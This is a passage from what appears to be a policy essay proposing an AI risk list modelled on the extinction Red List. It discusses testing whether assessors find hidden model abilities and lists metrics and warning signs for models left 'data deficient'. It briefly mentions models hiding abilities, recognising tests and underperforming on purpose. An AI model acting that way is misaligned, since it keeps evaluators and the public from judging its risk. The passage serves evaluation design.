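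This would be a good test of whether assessors can find hidden abilities, though a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that a model hides on its own. Neither test can show how often models in the high tier lead to disasters.

Comparing the AI list with other AI schemes would take less work but be less informative. The Red List agrees fairly well with other systems for judging extinction risk, which is some evidence in its favour. But AI schemes mostly draw on the same few published tests, so their ratings could easily agree and all be wrong.

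### Signs that entries are being left in the category

The simplest figure to publish is the median time that models spend as data deficient, but it is misleading if it leaves out models still in the category. Suppose ten models enter together. Four leave after two months, and the other six are still there after 18 months. The median is two months for the four that left, but more than 18 months for all ten. The list should publish the median for all the models that entered.

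The share of all models that are data deficient is less useful. It can rise when testers start work on neglected models, and it can fall when assessors start putting doubtful cases in the low tier or when someone adds a large batch of easy entries.

These figures would be more informative, although the warning levels are only suggestions:

| Figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Median time in the category, including models still there | Longer than developers usually take to release a successor |
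| Data deficient models with no new test in six months | More than half |
| Models moved to the low tier without new evidence | Any |
| Overdue entries | More than a quarter |
| Models retired while still data deficient | A rising share |

The list should publish these figures separately for each tag, because a long median for "test recognition or underperformance" may only mean that the research is difficult, while one for "limited access" would mean that developers were still refusing what testers had asked for. The list could name those developers.

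When a developer withdraws a model that is still in the category, the list should keep the entry and record the date of withdrawal. Deleting it would shrink the backlog and make the other figures look better, although nobody had learned anything about the model's risk. The entry should count as a failure to determine that risk while people were using the model.
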